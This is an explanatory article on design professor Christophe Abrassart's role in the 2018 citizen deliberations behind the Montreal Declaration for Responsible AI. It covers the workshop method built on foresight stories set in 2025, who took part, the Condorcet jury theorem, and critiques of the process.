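# Christophe Abrassart and the citizen co-construction of the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI

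## Who Christophe Abrassart is and how the Montreal Declaration began

Christophe Abrassart is a professor of design at Université de Montréal. In 2018 he and the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac directed the public deliberations behind the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ten ethical principles for AI that the university published that December. More than 500 people took part, most of them in Quebec. At a typical session, a small group in a public library read a short story about life with AI in 2025, then discussed what was troubling in it and what Quebec should do before then.

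The process was organised around co-construction and foresight. In co-construction, citizens, experts and stakeholders (unions, companies, associations, professional orders) deliberated on a preliminary text and proposed measures. A team of researchers then wrote the final version. Foresight, *prospective* in French, means studying several possible futures to decide what to do now.

### From ecodesign to the future of the city

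Abrassart trained in philosophy and management rather than computing. *Dr. Christophe Abrassart*, a profile on the academic information site ScholarLink, lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Université Paris 1 and a doctorate in management sciences from Mines ParisTech, a French engineering school. Before he joined the university, he worked for more than ten years in research, management, auditing and consulting, on ecodesign (designing products to do less environmental damage), corporate social responsibility and foresight. According to ScholarLink, he became an assistant professor at the School of Design in late 2011 and an associate professor in June 2018, in the middle of the Declaration year. The university's 2018 documents confirm the school but give no dates, so the months are best treated as approximate. He was still presenting his work under the school's name in June 2022.

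He also co-directs a graduate diploma in strategic ecodesign and the Lab Ville Prospective, a group in the university's Faculty of Planning that applies foresight to cities.

Some of his earlier work concerned libraries. In 2014 he and Sébastien Proulx helped Sophie Riendeau draw a plan for a library as a "third place", a public place that is neither home nor work and has many uses besides lending books. A year later Abrassart, Philippe Gauthier, Proulx and Marie Martel published a study of two codesign projects in the renovation of Montreal's city libraries. Codesign means designing a service, an object or a policy with the people it affects, so readers and librarians would help architects design a library. The study's title asks whether social design could be a "sociology of associations" by other means. The phrase recalls the sociologist Bruno Latour, who studied society by tracing the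 ties between people and things.

Dilhac and Abrassart (2018) cite that study in *Démarche et méthodologie*, the part of the Declaration's report that explains its method, when they justify holding the citizen cafés, three-hour workshops open to all, in public libraries. Quebec's libraries were then adding digital training, discussion spaces and tool loans to their book collections, and Dilhac and Abrassart expected them to have a key role in how AI entered society. Martel, the study's co-author from library science, joined the working group on deliberation.

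The other half of his background is the lab. Abrassart (2022), in *La prospective stratégique pour imaginer les transitions socio-écologiques*, lists its main projects:

- a circular economy for Montreal in 2026, with shared green alleys in the Rosemont district (2016)
- living, working and going out close to home in Rosemont–La Petite-Patrie in 2037 (2017)
- the Parc Jean-Drapeau, a large city park, in 2037 (2017)
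- the co-construction of the Montreal Declaration (2018)
- a carbon-neutral Montreal in 2050, for the city's planning department (2020–2021)

The Declaration is the only project on the list that isn't about streets, parks or carbon. Abrassart calls the method these projects share *co-design prospectif*, or codesign through stories about the future. It is a form of participatory foresight, in which members of the public explore possible futures alongside specialists.

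Abrassart's slides also define foresight as imagining the objects, places and infrastructure that could shape a society, in order to design better public policy. He distinguishes it from, among other things, a weather forecast, a traffic app that shows current road conditions, an extension of current technical and economic trends, and a film like *Blade Runner 2049*. On this view, the future is not fixed in advance, because it results from what people do together. There was also a practical motive. In *Fabriquer la ville de demain par le projet exploratoire*, Lavoie, Abrassart and Scherrer (2019) described a gap between the problems cities will face and the tools planners have now, and they turned to innovation methods from industry to narrow it.

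### The forum of November 2017

The Declaration began elsewhere in the university. By 2017 Montreal was a major centre of AI research, with the institutes Mila and IVADO and a growing number of start-ups. That year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gathered researchers for three days at Asilomar in California. Yoshua Bengio, the best-known AI scientist in Montreal, attended the meeting, which produced 23 principles for AI that more than 1,200 researchers signed.

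Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funders, then organised their own international meeting on the social effects of AI. It was held on 2 and 3 November 2017 at the Palais des congrès, the city's convention centre. Travers (2017) reported in *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI* that about 400 people came from AI research, other academic fields and government. The programme in Ville de Montréal's *Forum AI responsible* (2017) included cybersecurity, the accountability of algorithms, legal responsibility, health care and the planning of "intelligent cities". Several of these subjects became workshop themes the next year.

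At the close of the forum, the organisers presented the preliminary declaration, a short text based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Nine people had drafted it. Four were philosophers or ethicists (Dilhac, Martin Gibert, Christine Tappolet and Peter Railton of the University of Michigan). Two were computer scientists: Bengio and McGill University's Joëlle Pineau, who also directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal. The other three were a law professor, a professor of public health and the scientific programs director of IVADO.

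So experts picked the starting values before any citizen had a say. Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledge this, and describe the first text as schematic and deliberately simple and consensual, so that the public could interpret it and add to it. Meetup's *AI Ethics*, an announcement from the period, also presents the seven as key values for a "first phase" and invites the public to contribute. Starting from someone else's list may still have limited how freely people could add to it, and the changes between 2017 and 2018 can help show whether it did.

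### What separates a value from a principle

Dilhac and Abrassart distinguish values from principles because naming a value, such as "privacy" or "well-being", does not tell people what to do. A value names something that matters, while a principle is a norm that spells out how people ought to relate to it. That relation can differ from one value to the next. Well-being is something to maximise, so we must increase the well-being of sentient beings. Autonomy is something to respect or protect, so we must respect the autonomy of moral beings.

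A duty to increase something allows a loss in one place in exchange for a larger gain elsewhere, while a duty to respect something mostly forbids that exchange. A phone that locks itself at midnight so that its owner gets some sleep may well increase his well-being, and if a million people own one, the gains add up. But it does not respect his autonomy, however large the total gain.

The two duties also cover different beings. A cat can suffer, so it has a claim under the well-being principle, but probably not under the autonomy principle, which concerns moral beings.

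Traces of this scheme survive in the finished text. The well-being principle of Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) allows an AI system to be a source of ill-being only if it makes possible a greater well-being than people could otherwise reach, a trade-off that maximisation permits. The autonomy principle combines both relations in one sentence, which requires AI systems to respect people's autonomy and to aim to increase their control over their lives. The 2018 report also uses its terms inconsistently, since a diagram gives the preliminary declaration "7 principles" although the surrounding text counts seven values. The difference is minor because the 2017 text attached principles to each value, but it explains why accounts disagree on whether the ten principles grew out of seven values or seven principles.

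### The year of workshops

Public work on the text began with a workshop on 16 to 18 February 2018, according to the calendar in Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*. About thirty students took part at the winter school of the Institut du Nouveau Monde, a Quebec organisation that promotes public participation. The first citizen café followed on 3 March at the Père-Ambroise library in Montreal. By 27 April the team had run eight cafés in libraries in and around Montreal and in Quebec City.

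It had also held two co-construction days, full-day workshops that brought citizens together with experts and stakeholders. The first was on 13 March at the Société des arts technologiques, a digital arts centre in Montreal, and the second was on 6 April at the Musée de la civilisation in Quebec City. The rest of the winter round consisted of a discussion at the Maison d'Haïti, a community centre in Montreal, and two sessions in an undergraduate course on ethics and security.

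On 14 June the team released an interim report on what the citizens had said. The autumn sessions were fewer and more specialised. Professionals from arts and culture organisations met on 25 September. On 9 October, Dilhac and Abrassart opened a workshop at the Canadian embassy's cultural centre in Paris with Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne. Participants discussed scenarios on democracy and fake news, the environment, and work, according to Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction workshop in Paris*. About fifty union officials and employees met on 17 October.

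Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) dates the final text to 4 December 2018. The signing took place back at the Société des arts technologiques, and Robohub's *The Montreal Declaration* reports that about 500 people attended.

Accounts of that year differ on the number of events and the period they covered. Dilhac and Abrassart give about fifteen workshops "in three months" on one page and about fifteen between February and October on another. In testimony to Canada's Parliament, available on openparliament.ca, Dilhac spoke of more than twenty public events over eight months and added Brussels to the list of places. Most of the differences make sense when checked against the calendar, which lists fourteen workshops and discussions between mid-February and the end of April, roughly matching "about fifteen in three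 months". The longer period includes the autumn sessions, and the higher total probably includes talks and other public events.

### Who did what

The 2018 report credits Dilhac as the instigator of the project. He belonged to the forum's scientific committee and to the group that drafted the preliminary declaration. Abrassart is not listed as a member of either. His name first appears when the deliberations start, and it is on nearly all the later team lists in Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*.

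| Part of the work | Leader | Dilhac | Abrassart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific committee of the 2017 forum | none listed | member | not listed |
| Drafting of the preliminary declaration | none listed | member | not listed |
| Citizen deliberation and co-construction | Abrassart | member | leader |
| Development of the final Declaration | Dilhac | leader | member |
| Analysis and recommendations | Abrassart, Dilhac and Pascale Lehoux | co-leader | co-leader |

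Nathalie Voarino, then a doctoral candidate in bioethics, was the scientific coordinator of the whole team. The university's repository lists her as third author of the complete report, *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino, 2018). Lehoux, the third leader for analysis and recommendations, is a professor of public health. Lise Gauvin, dean of the university's School of Public Health, led the evaluation of the process.

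The scientific team for the final Declaration had fourteen members, including all nine drafters of the preliminary text. Abrassart was one of the five newcomers. Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* credits the writing to this team, which drew on the consultation and on dialogue with experts and stakeholders. Citizens did not write the text themselves, though the word "co-construction" could suggest that they did. Dilhac and Abrassart likewise insist that the Declaration is not a mere transcript of what people said in the workshops. They also had online questionnaires, written submissions and expert round tables to work from.

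This makes it risky to credit the Declaration's ideas to Abrassart alone. Judging by the committee lists, the seven values are not his. A committee led by Dilhac produced the ten principles. Nine people, including Dilhac, wrote the stories set in 2025, even though these look like the work of Lab Ville Prospective alone. Crediting the philosophy to Dilhac, the philosopher, and the workshops to Abrassart, the designer, doesn't work either, because Abrassart also studied philosophy, both men belonged to the university-based Centre de recherche en éthique, and they co-signed the account of the method.

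Abrassart's influence is easiest to see in the foresight and codesign methods. The 2018 report credits the Lab Ville Prospective with the codesign method of the full-day workshops and with the report's diagram of the foresight process. It also quotes the historian Michel de Certeau on the future as something foreign that challenges the present, and the foresight writer Georges Amar on giving words to the unknown. Abrassart used both quotations again in a 2022 talk on climate policy, given under his name only. Together with the credits to his lab and the citation of his library study, this reuse is good evidence that the form of the workshops owes more to him than to anyone else on the team, though by itself it might show only that he repeated a passage he had co-written.

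## Why citizens were asked, and who took part

The experts who drafted the preliminary declaration could have finished the job among themselves. Dilhac and Abrassart give a democratic argument for bringing in the public instead. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI affects everyone's life.
2. Deciding how to use it means favouring some legitimate values over others.
3. No minority, even an expert one, may make such choices for everyone else.
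4. So citizens should take part in deciding where AI goes.

Dilhac and Abrassart see AI as a matter for citizens because many of its questions belong to public ethics, meaning hard collective choices about disputed practices that concern people as members of society. The fact that AI affects everyone is not a strong reason by itself, since aircraft maintenance affects everyone who flies and few passengers want a vote on it. An example of a question in public ethics is whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth if it will depress him and speed up the illness. The answer determines what anyone can expect from a doctor, so it isn't a matter for the doctor's conscience alone.

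Dilhac and Abrassart's AI example is a medical application that uses personal data without consent to cure serious diseases more effectively. A statistician could estimate how many more people would recover, but someone could accept that estimate and still rank consent above health. Dilhac and Abrassart regard such disagreement as normal in a modern democracy, so they leave the choice to its members as a whole.

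The argument is weakest where it moves from "everyone" to the workshop participants. If a minority can't decide for everyone, five hundred volunteers can't decide for Quebec either, and Quebec already has an elected parliament. Dilhac and Abrassart claim only that the workshops give the recommendations some democratic legitimacy, and they want the debate to continue wherever politicians and regulators make decisions.

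Dilhac and Abrassart also insist that co-construction is not an opinion poll. A pollster might ask whether people fear that AI will replace judges, and they think the answers are useful to governments and social scientists. But a respondent can answer in two seconds without giving a reason. Workshop participants had to argue for a position and then propose a measure, such as a law or a training programme.

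Experts have a supporting role in this scheme. Doctors, lawyers and computer scientists supply facts, such as how an algorithm learns to diagnose. Ethicists ensure good conditions for discussion, clarify what is at stake, and tell participants which of their arguments are mistaken or biased, and why. Dilhac and Abrassart call these tasks modest, but the last one gives an ethicist a good deal of influence. Correcting a misunderstood percentage is harmless, but it is riskier to treat, for example, a strong attachment to human doctors as a bias, because it may be a value rather than an error.

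Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledge that experts have biases too. Experts can be too hopeful or too gloomy about technologies they know well, and too confident when they predict where their field is going. The proposed remedy was to seat them at the tables as fellow citizens, which should also weaken their authority over the other participants. It might do so, but a librarian sitting next to a machine-learning researcher could still defer to him.

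### Ignorance, populism and four conditions

Dilhac and Abrassart answer two traditional objections to consulting the public. One is that ordinary people don't know enough science, logic or law to follow technical questions. The other is that demagogues can flatter popular prejudice and lead the public to unreasonable proposals, or even to tyranny over minorities. They reply that nobody can remove prejudice from individuals, including experts, but that a group can overcome it under the right conditions, of which they name four.

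The group must be diverse in social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin. This diversity serves inclusion and is also expected to improve the discussions, because people with different lives notice different things. Participants need accessible, reliable information before they start, since a diverse group that knows nothing may amplify its members' errors.

Moderation is meant to counter the biases that discussion produces. A group that starts out wary of AI will probably be hostile to it by the end, because people who lean the same way tend to push each other further. A human moderator can help, and the team also planned to add unexpected events to the stories to unsettle a group that was becoming more extreme. The organisers must repeat the exercise in many small groups, because this kind of discussion doesn't work with several million people at once.

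### What Condorcet's theorem can and can't do

To support the last condition, Dilhac and Abrassart draw on the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician of the French Revolution. The theorem concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If all voters have the same chance, above one half, of being right, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. The majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

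If 11 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. This is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of the chance that exactly k voters are right, which is C(11,k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), where C(11,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 11. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With 11 voters, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and with 101 voters, about 2%.

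Dilhac and Abrassart worry about this bad case because nobody can make sure that every member of a very large group is competent. They therefore let people talk to each other, accepting that this breaks Condorcet's independence condition, and say that well-organised deliberation secures the competence condition in exchange. The theorem requires both conditions, so it no longer guarantees anything here. Discussion can't guarantee competence either, since they themselves say that groups can drift to extremes.

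The exchange may still be worthwhile. Suppose, as an extreme case, that discussion makes all 11 people vote alike, so the group is only as accurate as one member. If discussion raises each person's accuracy from 60% to 70%, the group reaches 70%, below the 75% it would have reached by voting without discussion. Deliberation helps most when people start out badly informed. If it raises each person's accuracy from 40% to 55%, the group's accuracy rises from 25% to 55%.

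Repeating the discussion at several tables can restore some independence, if each table counts as one voter. If eleven independent tables were each right 70% of the time, a majority of them would be right about 92% of the time. But the Montreal tables were only partly independent. They worked from the same seven values and the same participant's booklet, so a slant in either could affect all of them. They also discussed eighteen different stories, so they were often answering different questions.

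A deeper problem is that it isn't clear what fact would make the majority right about the medical application, whereas a jury is right or wrong about whether the accused did it. Many philosophers hold that moral questions have correct answers, but if so, the case against leaving them to experts is weaker, because some people might be better at finding those answers. Condorcet's argument is more useful for factual questions, such as whether hackers could get at a hospital's data.

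The French edition of the Declaration (Université de Montréal, 2023) lists three benefits of deliberation: settling controversies collectively, improving the quality of reflection, and strengthening the legitimacy of the proposals. Condorcet's argument concerns only the quality of reflection. The argument that citizens are entitled to a say does not depend on his, but if they were consulted for that reason, it matters a great deal who came to the workshops.

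### Who came

Dilhac and Abrassart's breakdown by sex covers only 227 of the more than 500 participants, split 122 to 105. The interim report that Université de Montréal (2018) released in June has the same numbers, so the figures leave out everyone who took part in the autumn.

That explains only part of the gap. The Paris workshop breakdown in a chapter posted by Université de Montréal (2023) covers 22 people, and Montréal Declaration puts the union meeting at about 50. Adding both brings the count to roughly 300. The online consultation can't account for the rest, because the total Dilhac gave in his testimony on openparliament.ca includes only people who came in person.

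The charts on education and work count "respondents", so many participants probably never filled in a form. The total of 500 is plausible, since a typical café had three or four tables of six to ten people. The eight library cafés could therefore have drawn between 144 and 320 people, before counting the two full days. But the breakdown describes fewer than half of the 500, and the rest may have differed from those it describes.

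Dilhac and Abrassart report that a large majority of participants had post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34. This is unsurprising given how they were recruited. University faculties and research networks brought in people who develop or use AI, and partners advertised on their websites and social media. Each library's local efforts mattered most in reaching the general public. Anyone could come, so the participants were people with a free afternoon and an interest in the subject.

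The workshops met the diversity condition well for gender but poorly for age. The published charts cover sex, age, education and sector of work, but not ethnic origin. A delivery driver who left school at 16 has at least as much at stake in automation as a doctoral student, but was probably much less likely to attend.

Two philosophy students at the university, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran two-hour cafés outside the libraries, with very short stories and freer discussion. At one of them, held at the Maison d'Haïti on 25 April 2018, secondary-school students and retired people from the Saint-Michel neighbourhood discussed a smart refrigerator. They talked about cooking as something people do for each other, which takes social skill and a "touch of love", and asked whether it would still be authentic with such a refrigerator. None of this had come up in the other kinds of consultation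 that used the refrigerator story.

This is the best evidence in the report that diversity improves discussion, although it comes from a single afternoon or evening, and the format differed as well as the people. In the summary of the standard story, the refrigerator nudges a family towards healthier food and the question is how to share the gains with an insurer, which invites talk about money and health. A looser discussion might have led university graduates to mention the touch of love too, so both the people and the format probably mattered.

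### A lottery in Switzerland

The organisers of a citizens' assembly on AI, held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, recruited differently. They started with 7,000 randomly selected addresses from the Federal Statistical Office. *Assemblée citoyenne sur l'intelligence artificielle* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports that 734 people answered the questionnaire and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then chose 40 by a weighted lottery, in which each volunteer's chance depended on age, sex, education and political position, so that the group would resemble the population.

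University graduates were more likely than others to volunteer, and people at the right-hand end of the political scale were less likely. Graduates made up 44.0% of those who answered and 49.2% of those who volunteered, but the lottery and the replacements for people who dropped out brought their share down to 37.5%. People at the right-hand end of the scale made up 11.2% of those who answered, 6.8% of volunteers and 8.1% of the final group. A fifth of the final group was under 30, and 22.5% were 60 or over.

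| | Library café, 2018 | Co-construction day, 2018 | Swiss assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 days |
| Introduction to the subject | 30 minutes | 1 hour | most of the first day, then expert hearings |
| Participants | anyone who came | citizens, experts and stakeholders | 40 residents chosen by weighted lottery |

The Swiss method fits the argument about diversity better. It also better meets the information condition, since half an hour is very little time to learn what AI is and what ethical issues it raises. But it doesn't remove self-selection. Nine in ten people never answered the letter, and EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put some of them off. A lottery can correct for age or education, but not for interest in AI unless the weights include it. Montreal also reached more than ten times as many people, in places where they already went.

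### Does setting rules amount to approval?

Some participants and observers had a more basic objection. They said that setting ethical principles for AI endorses it, along with the idea that technology can organise society rationally, and they asked why the effort shouldn't go into criticising AI instead.

Dilhac and Abrassart take this seriously and grant that past innovations have given people reasons for distrust. They reply that deploring the effects of AI will not stop innovation or change its course, but that deliberation may steer it. They ask critics to take part in deliberation rather than undermine every attempt at it.

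The reply assumes that AI is coming regardless, which is part of what the critics dispute. The workshops were based on a similar assumption, because café participants were asked for an initiative that would help Quebec deploy AI responsibly. A group that wanted no deployment had to argue against its instructions. Still, researchers and other specialists on work at one table in Montreal put "technological determinism" among their priority issues. Dilhac and Abrassart themselves, discussing a medical chatbot called Melody, ask whether the money would be better spent on training doctors.

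Jennifer Raso, a law professor at McGill University, takes the criticism further in *Responsible AI* (2024). She uses the Declaration as her main example of a movement in which technologists and their partners try to regulate AI themselves. She describes some of its consultations as "democratic-like" and compares the movement to corporate social responsibility, because those who join it set the terms on which the public discusses responsibility. The way participants were recruited and the expert-written starting values give her argument some support. But Dilhac and Abrassart also wanted legislation where it was needed, so self-regulation describes only part of their aim.

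In Switzerland, participants became friendlier to AI on average after taking part, according to the exit questionnaire that 39 of the 40 completed. The host, an AI research centre, could have influenced this result, although participants rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They also called for limits on how far AI systems may make decisions on their own.

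## How stories set in 2025 were used to debate AI

The organisers used stories set in 2025 as "trigger scenarios", giving one to each table to find out what the seven values of the preliminary declaration might mean in a hospital or on a street. Dilhac and Abrassart chose 2025 because it was close and fell in the middle of the decade in which they expected AI to spread through society.

The method, which they credit to Abrassart's Lab Ville Prospective, has three steps:

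1. Explore together which ethical issues AI could raise in a sector in 2025.
2. Work back from there to recommendations for 2018–2020.
3. Act on the recommendations collectively, first through experiments.

The second step, backcasting, is unusual in that it works backwards from an imagined future. A planner supposes that Montreal already has self-driving cars in 2025 and that people are quarrelling over them, then asks what the city should have done in 2019. A forecast would instead start from the present and estimate how many self-driving cars the city will have in 2025. Backcasting can produce answers worth acting on even if the story never comes true.

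A workshop could complete only the first two steps. The third was action, which was up to governments, companies and researchers. For this step, participants wrote a newspaper front page, dated 2020, that announced the launch of their main measure. Dilhac and Abrassart wanted them to get a sense of how long collective action takes and what organisational constraints it faces.

### From story to front page

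The nine writers included Abrassart, Dilhac, the ethicist Martin Gibert, and doctoral students in robotics, criminology, bioethics and communication. They built each story from a problem in one sector, a user's experience in 2025, an AI technique with the data it needs, and one or more ethical issues.

In the "digital twins" story, Olivier learns from his phone that one of his 126 digital twins has been diagnosed with depression. In the story, a digital twin is a real person with similar biology and health. Health Canada finds these people by clustering, in which a program sorts a population into groups of similar people without the groups being defined in advance. Its data include Olivier's daily steps, sleep, medical history and social media posts. He is advised to seek preventive treatment, work less than 40 hours a week and exercise more, but he ignores the advice because he is busy with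 a contract that matters for his career. Over the following months, he learns that 25 of his twins have a similar diagnosis.

The writers gave privacy as the example of an ethical issue in this story, but the ending raises another. One twin in 126 would be easy to ignore, but 25 is about one in five, and Olivier still doesn't know whether he will become ill. Participants could therefore debate how far someone should follow a statistic about people like him.

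Dilhac and Abrassart published five of the stories in full:

| Story | Sector problem | AI technique | Example of an ethical issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twins | preventive care based on similar profiles | clustering | privacy of health data |
| Self-driving car | safety and sharing the street | learning from labelled examples and by trial and error | fair sharing of public space |
| AlterEgo, a classroom assistant | personalised learning at school | learning from labelled examples and by trial and error | privacy of pupils' data |
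| Parole decision | a judge's choice under uncertainty | learning from past cases of reoffending | autonomy and critical knowledge |
| Responsible restructuring | job changes at a logistics company | any AI that changes jobs | fair sharing of productivity gains |

Between February and May 2018, participants debated eighteen stories in all. In some of the others, a companion robot reports to an 80-year-old woman's family on her health, a smart toy may not be loyal to the child who owns it, and a company's training committee gets members who represent the robots.

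Each participant received a booklet with the principles of the preliminary declaration, a glossary, and a list of possible types of measure with examples. People first wrote issues on Post-its alone, which let quieter participants put up an idea before more confident ones had spoken. Participants at each table then discussed and grouped the notes, voted with coloured stickers, and copied three priority issues onto a poster. After that, they discussed measures and wrote the headline and first paragraph of the invented *Journal de l'IA responsable*.

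The organisers adapted the discussion format from the "world café", in which people move from table to table. In Montreal, participants stayed at one table so that the discussion could go deeper. They could also raise an "orphan" issue, one that matched no existing principle, and propose an addition to the Declaration.

Dilhac and Abrassart hoped to produce a reproducible, adaptable kit and publish it as open source. They seem to have only partly succeeded. Their report has the workshop timetables, summaries of all eighteen stories and the full texts of five, which is enough for a librarian to run a session with some effort. But they do not appear to have released the complete kit, with its booklet and poster, as open source.

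The closest thing to it is the Montréal Declaration's *Integrating the Ethics of AI in Higher Education*, a toolkit for Quebec secondary schools and colleges that contains the co-construction method, scenarios and a teachers' guide. It followed a project that Algora Lab, a research group that includes Dilhac, ran in 2020 and 2021. Members of the group also wrote *Penser l'intelligence artificielle responsable* (Dilhac, Mai and colleagues), a deliberation guide for communities. Algora Lab (2020) dated its Catalan edition to June 2020. The guide explains AI and the rules of a good discussion, but it has no trigger scenarios, and Abrassart is not credited as an author.

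According to the Montréal Declaration's *Initiatives linked to the Declaration*, Mila and Algora Lab also used the co-construction approach in a UNESCO consultation in the summer of 2020, with 611 participants from 54 countries.

### Eight citizens and a self-driving car

One of the two tables that Dilhac and Abrassart describe in detail met for three hours in a Montreal public library. Its eight members were interested in new technology and often cycled or walked with their families, which probably affected what they noticed.

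In their story, two Montreal districts have formed a pilot zone that gives priority to self-driving cars. The cars travel at 25 km/h, except at rush hour on a few large avenues, where they may go at 50 km/h behind barriers that keep pedestrians off the road. They are set to be "altruistic", so in an accident they protect the greatest number of people, even if that harms the person inside. Cyclists resent losing the street to the barriers. They hold protest rides and throw themselves in front of the cars, knowing that the altruistic setting will keep them safe.

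Samia, a massage therapist, likes the slow traffic because her cat Linus wanders around the neighbourhood. Her husband Robin, out of love, has secretly switched her car to a "selfish" setting so that it protects her first. One October morning, a protester called Laurène crosses a barrier and jumps in front of the car, which hits and badly injures her. Technicians at the traffic control centre had also failed to slow the car from 50 to 10 km/h.

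On Post-its, participants asked who was responsible for the accident, whether roads would be laid out differently in poor and rich neighbourhoods, whether anyone could trace everybody's trips, and whether there would be less room for spontaneity. Someone worried that hackers could take over whole fleets. The preliminary declaration had no principle covering this, so the participants proposed adding one on security.

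After about 45 minutes of discussion, they voted for three priority issues:

- **Security:** a centralised system keeps traffic flowing but is easy to hack.
- **Justice:** the cars' settings could depend on social class, with one setting for trips in poor neighbourhoods and another for VIPs.
- **Well-being and autonomy:** people could lose spontaneity and freedom of movement, and the system would know where they are.

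Liability for the accident didn't make the list, although the story ends with one.

The participants at the table then proposed six measures, and Dilhac and Abrassart describe three of them. One was training in collective vigilance, modelled on the driving licence. Another was a committee with members from different groups and real power to decide how to respond to incidents and injustices. The third was a review of the city's urban plan during the transition.

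The front page, dated 13 March 2020, announced the "first workshop in autonomous-mobility literacy". Quebec's public libraries would teach people to be vigilant together, share the street with self-driving vehicles, understand the regulations and the cars' settings, and get involved in the city's committee. There would also be trial sessions. Dilhac and Abrassart praise the change from "autonomous cars" to "autonomous mobility" because it allows for trips that combine several means of transport.

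The result is still rather mild compared with the problems the participants at the table had found. A library course wouldn't stop anyone from selling VIP settings. The committee might, but the front page reduces it to one item on the course syllabus. The format may be part of the reason, since a headline and a paragraph leave room for only one main idea.

### Paradigm bias and the Moral Machine

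Dilhac and Abrassart value this table's work mainly because it escaped what they call paradigm bias, in which an established way of posing a problem can determine which issues people see in it. Their example is the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid hitting someone. The site adapts the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. A visitor who thinks the real injustice is that rich neighbourhoods will get the better roads can't express that on the site.

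Their other example comes from transport design, where the "speed-distance" paradigm puts speed and distance at the centre of every question. The writers of the car story tried to avoid this paradigm by making the cars slow and giving priority to smooth traffic in a crowded city.

The contrast with the Moral Machine is useful, but it is weak evidence about what the public thinks. The two exercises had different purposes, since researchers need fixed options to compare many people's answers to the same dilemma. Dilhac and Abrassart also picked this table as an illustration, and its eight participants, who like to cycle and walk, may care more than most people about who owns the street.

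### Did the writers steer the debate?

The writers had already listed the fair sharing of public space as the car story's ethical issue before the discussion began, so it isn't surprising that justice came up. The participants deserve more credit for the class-based settings, which aren't in the story. Their proposed solution, a course in public libraries, may also owe something to the venue, since they met in a public library as guests of organisers who expected libraries to have a key role in AI.

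The evidence of steering is clearer at the other table Dilhac and Abrassart describe, which met during the full-day workshop in Montreal. Its members were about ten researchers and experts on work, including a union employee, and one citizen who had already been to a library café. In their story, an ecological logistics company with 3,000 employees may cut 1,000 jobs because of AI and robots. Its union representative wants a cooperative to process data, while investors push for a quick deal with a web giant. Near the end, the characters wish they had asked a public service for advice earlier, but they hadn't known which one to ask.

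The table's front page announced a new interministerial committee on the digital transition, with a programme to support cooperatives of self-employed workers. Both ideas more or less came from the story. The participants also announced a two-billion-dollar insurance fund to help people retrain, financed by AI's productivity gains, and a ten-billion-dollar fund for digital literacy, neither of which was in the story.

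The more serious worry is that AI's arrival was a given in the stories, as it was in the instructions at the cafés. The characters can resist it. Olivier ignores his health advice, and a judge overrules an algorithm that puts a woman's risk of reoffending at 80%, because he wants her to try a rehabilitation programme too new to have any data. But in none of the eighteen stories has Quebec rejected a technology and lived with the consequences. A nineteenth story about that would have taken little effort to write and would have given sceptics a scenario to build on.

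The experts on work noticed the problem anyway. Time pressure drives their story, and they objected that such talk of urgency leaves no time for an informed democratic debate. So people can still attack the premise of a trigger scenario, though it probably helps if they are specialists who are used to doing so.

### Agreement and dissent

Each table ended with one poster and one front page, which could hide disagreement. The stickers clustered on a few issues at the car table but were spread almost evenly at the table on work, so the group there arrived at its three priorities partly by merging ideas. Because the two posters have the same form, a reader could not tell from them which group had really agreed.

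Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, describe a workshop that did not seek consensus because they thought doing so tends to suppress conflicting interests and minority views. The format was otherwise similar to Montreal's. Small groups of seven to nine people imagined a desirable world ten years ahead, worked back to present actions and clustered their ideas on sticky notes. But the 75 people who registered were mostly from universities, industry and non-profit organisations, so the workshop did not test the format with the general public.

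Participants largely agreed about the future they wanted but disagreed about how to get there. Some wanted laws requiring companies to open their AI models to outsiders, while others wanted openness only under certain conditions. The researchers found such tensions mainly by comparing proposals that were hard to reconcile, rather than by watching people argue. Dropping the goal of consensus apparently didn't make the discussion more heated, but it kept incompatible proposals in the record.

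The Montreal workshops could have had much of this benefit and kept the front page just by adding a box for objections to the poster. Dilhac and Abrassart accept in principle that a table's discussion may end in a "deliberative disagreement", a term they take from the political scientists Loïc Blondiaux and Yves Sintomer, but the kit they describe has no obvious place to record one. Dilhac, Mai and colleagues state more explicitly in a later guide that deliberation doesn't necessarily aim at consensus and should also bring out differences of opinion and the reasons behind them.

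Still, it's useful to make a group choose. A government can't both require openness and leave it optional, and people who must agree on one measure have to think harder about its drawbacks than people who can list ten.

### A 2025 without general-purpose chatbots

The stories had barely touched on the AI systems that were most discussed when 2025 arrived. The *Status Report on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology* (2025) from Obvia, Quebec's observatory on these impacts, describes the arrival of ChatGPT and generative AI in 2022 and 2023 as a technological revolution. In the 2018 stories, nearly every system has one job, such as running a fridge, screening job applicants or predicting crime. The closest to a modern chatbot is probably Nao, which helps a speaker prepare a presentation and update it as students react.

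This would be a serious failure for a forecast, but Abrassart doesn't claim to make forecasts. In a March 2025 webinar, he described foresight as a detour through the future to design better plans for today (Nantel, 2025, *Participation publique dans les projets d’IA et de numérique*).

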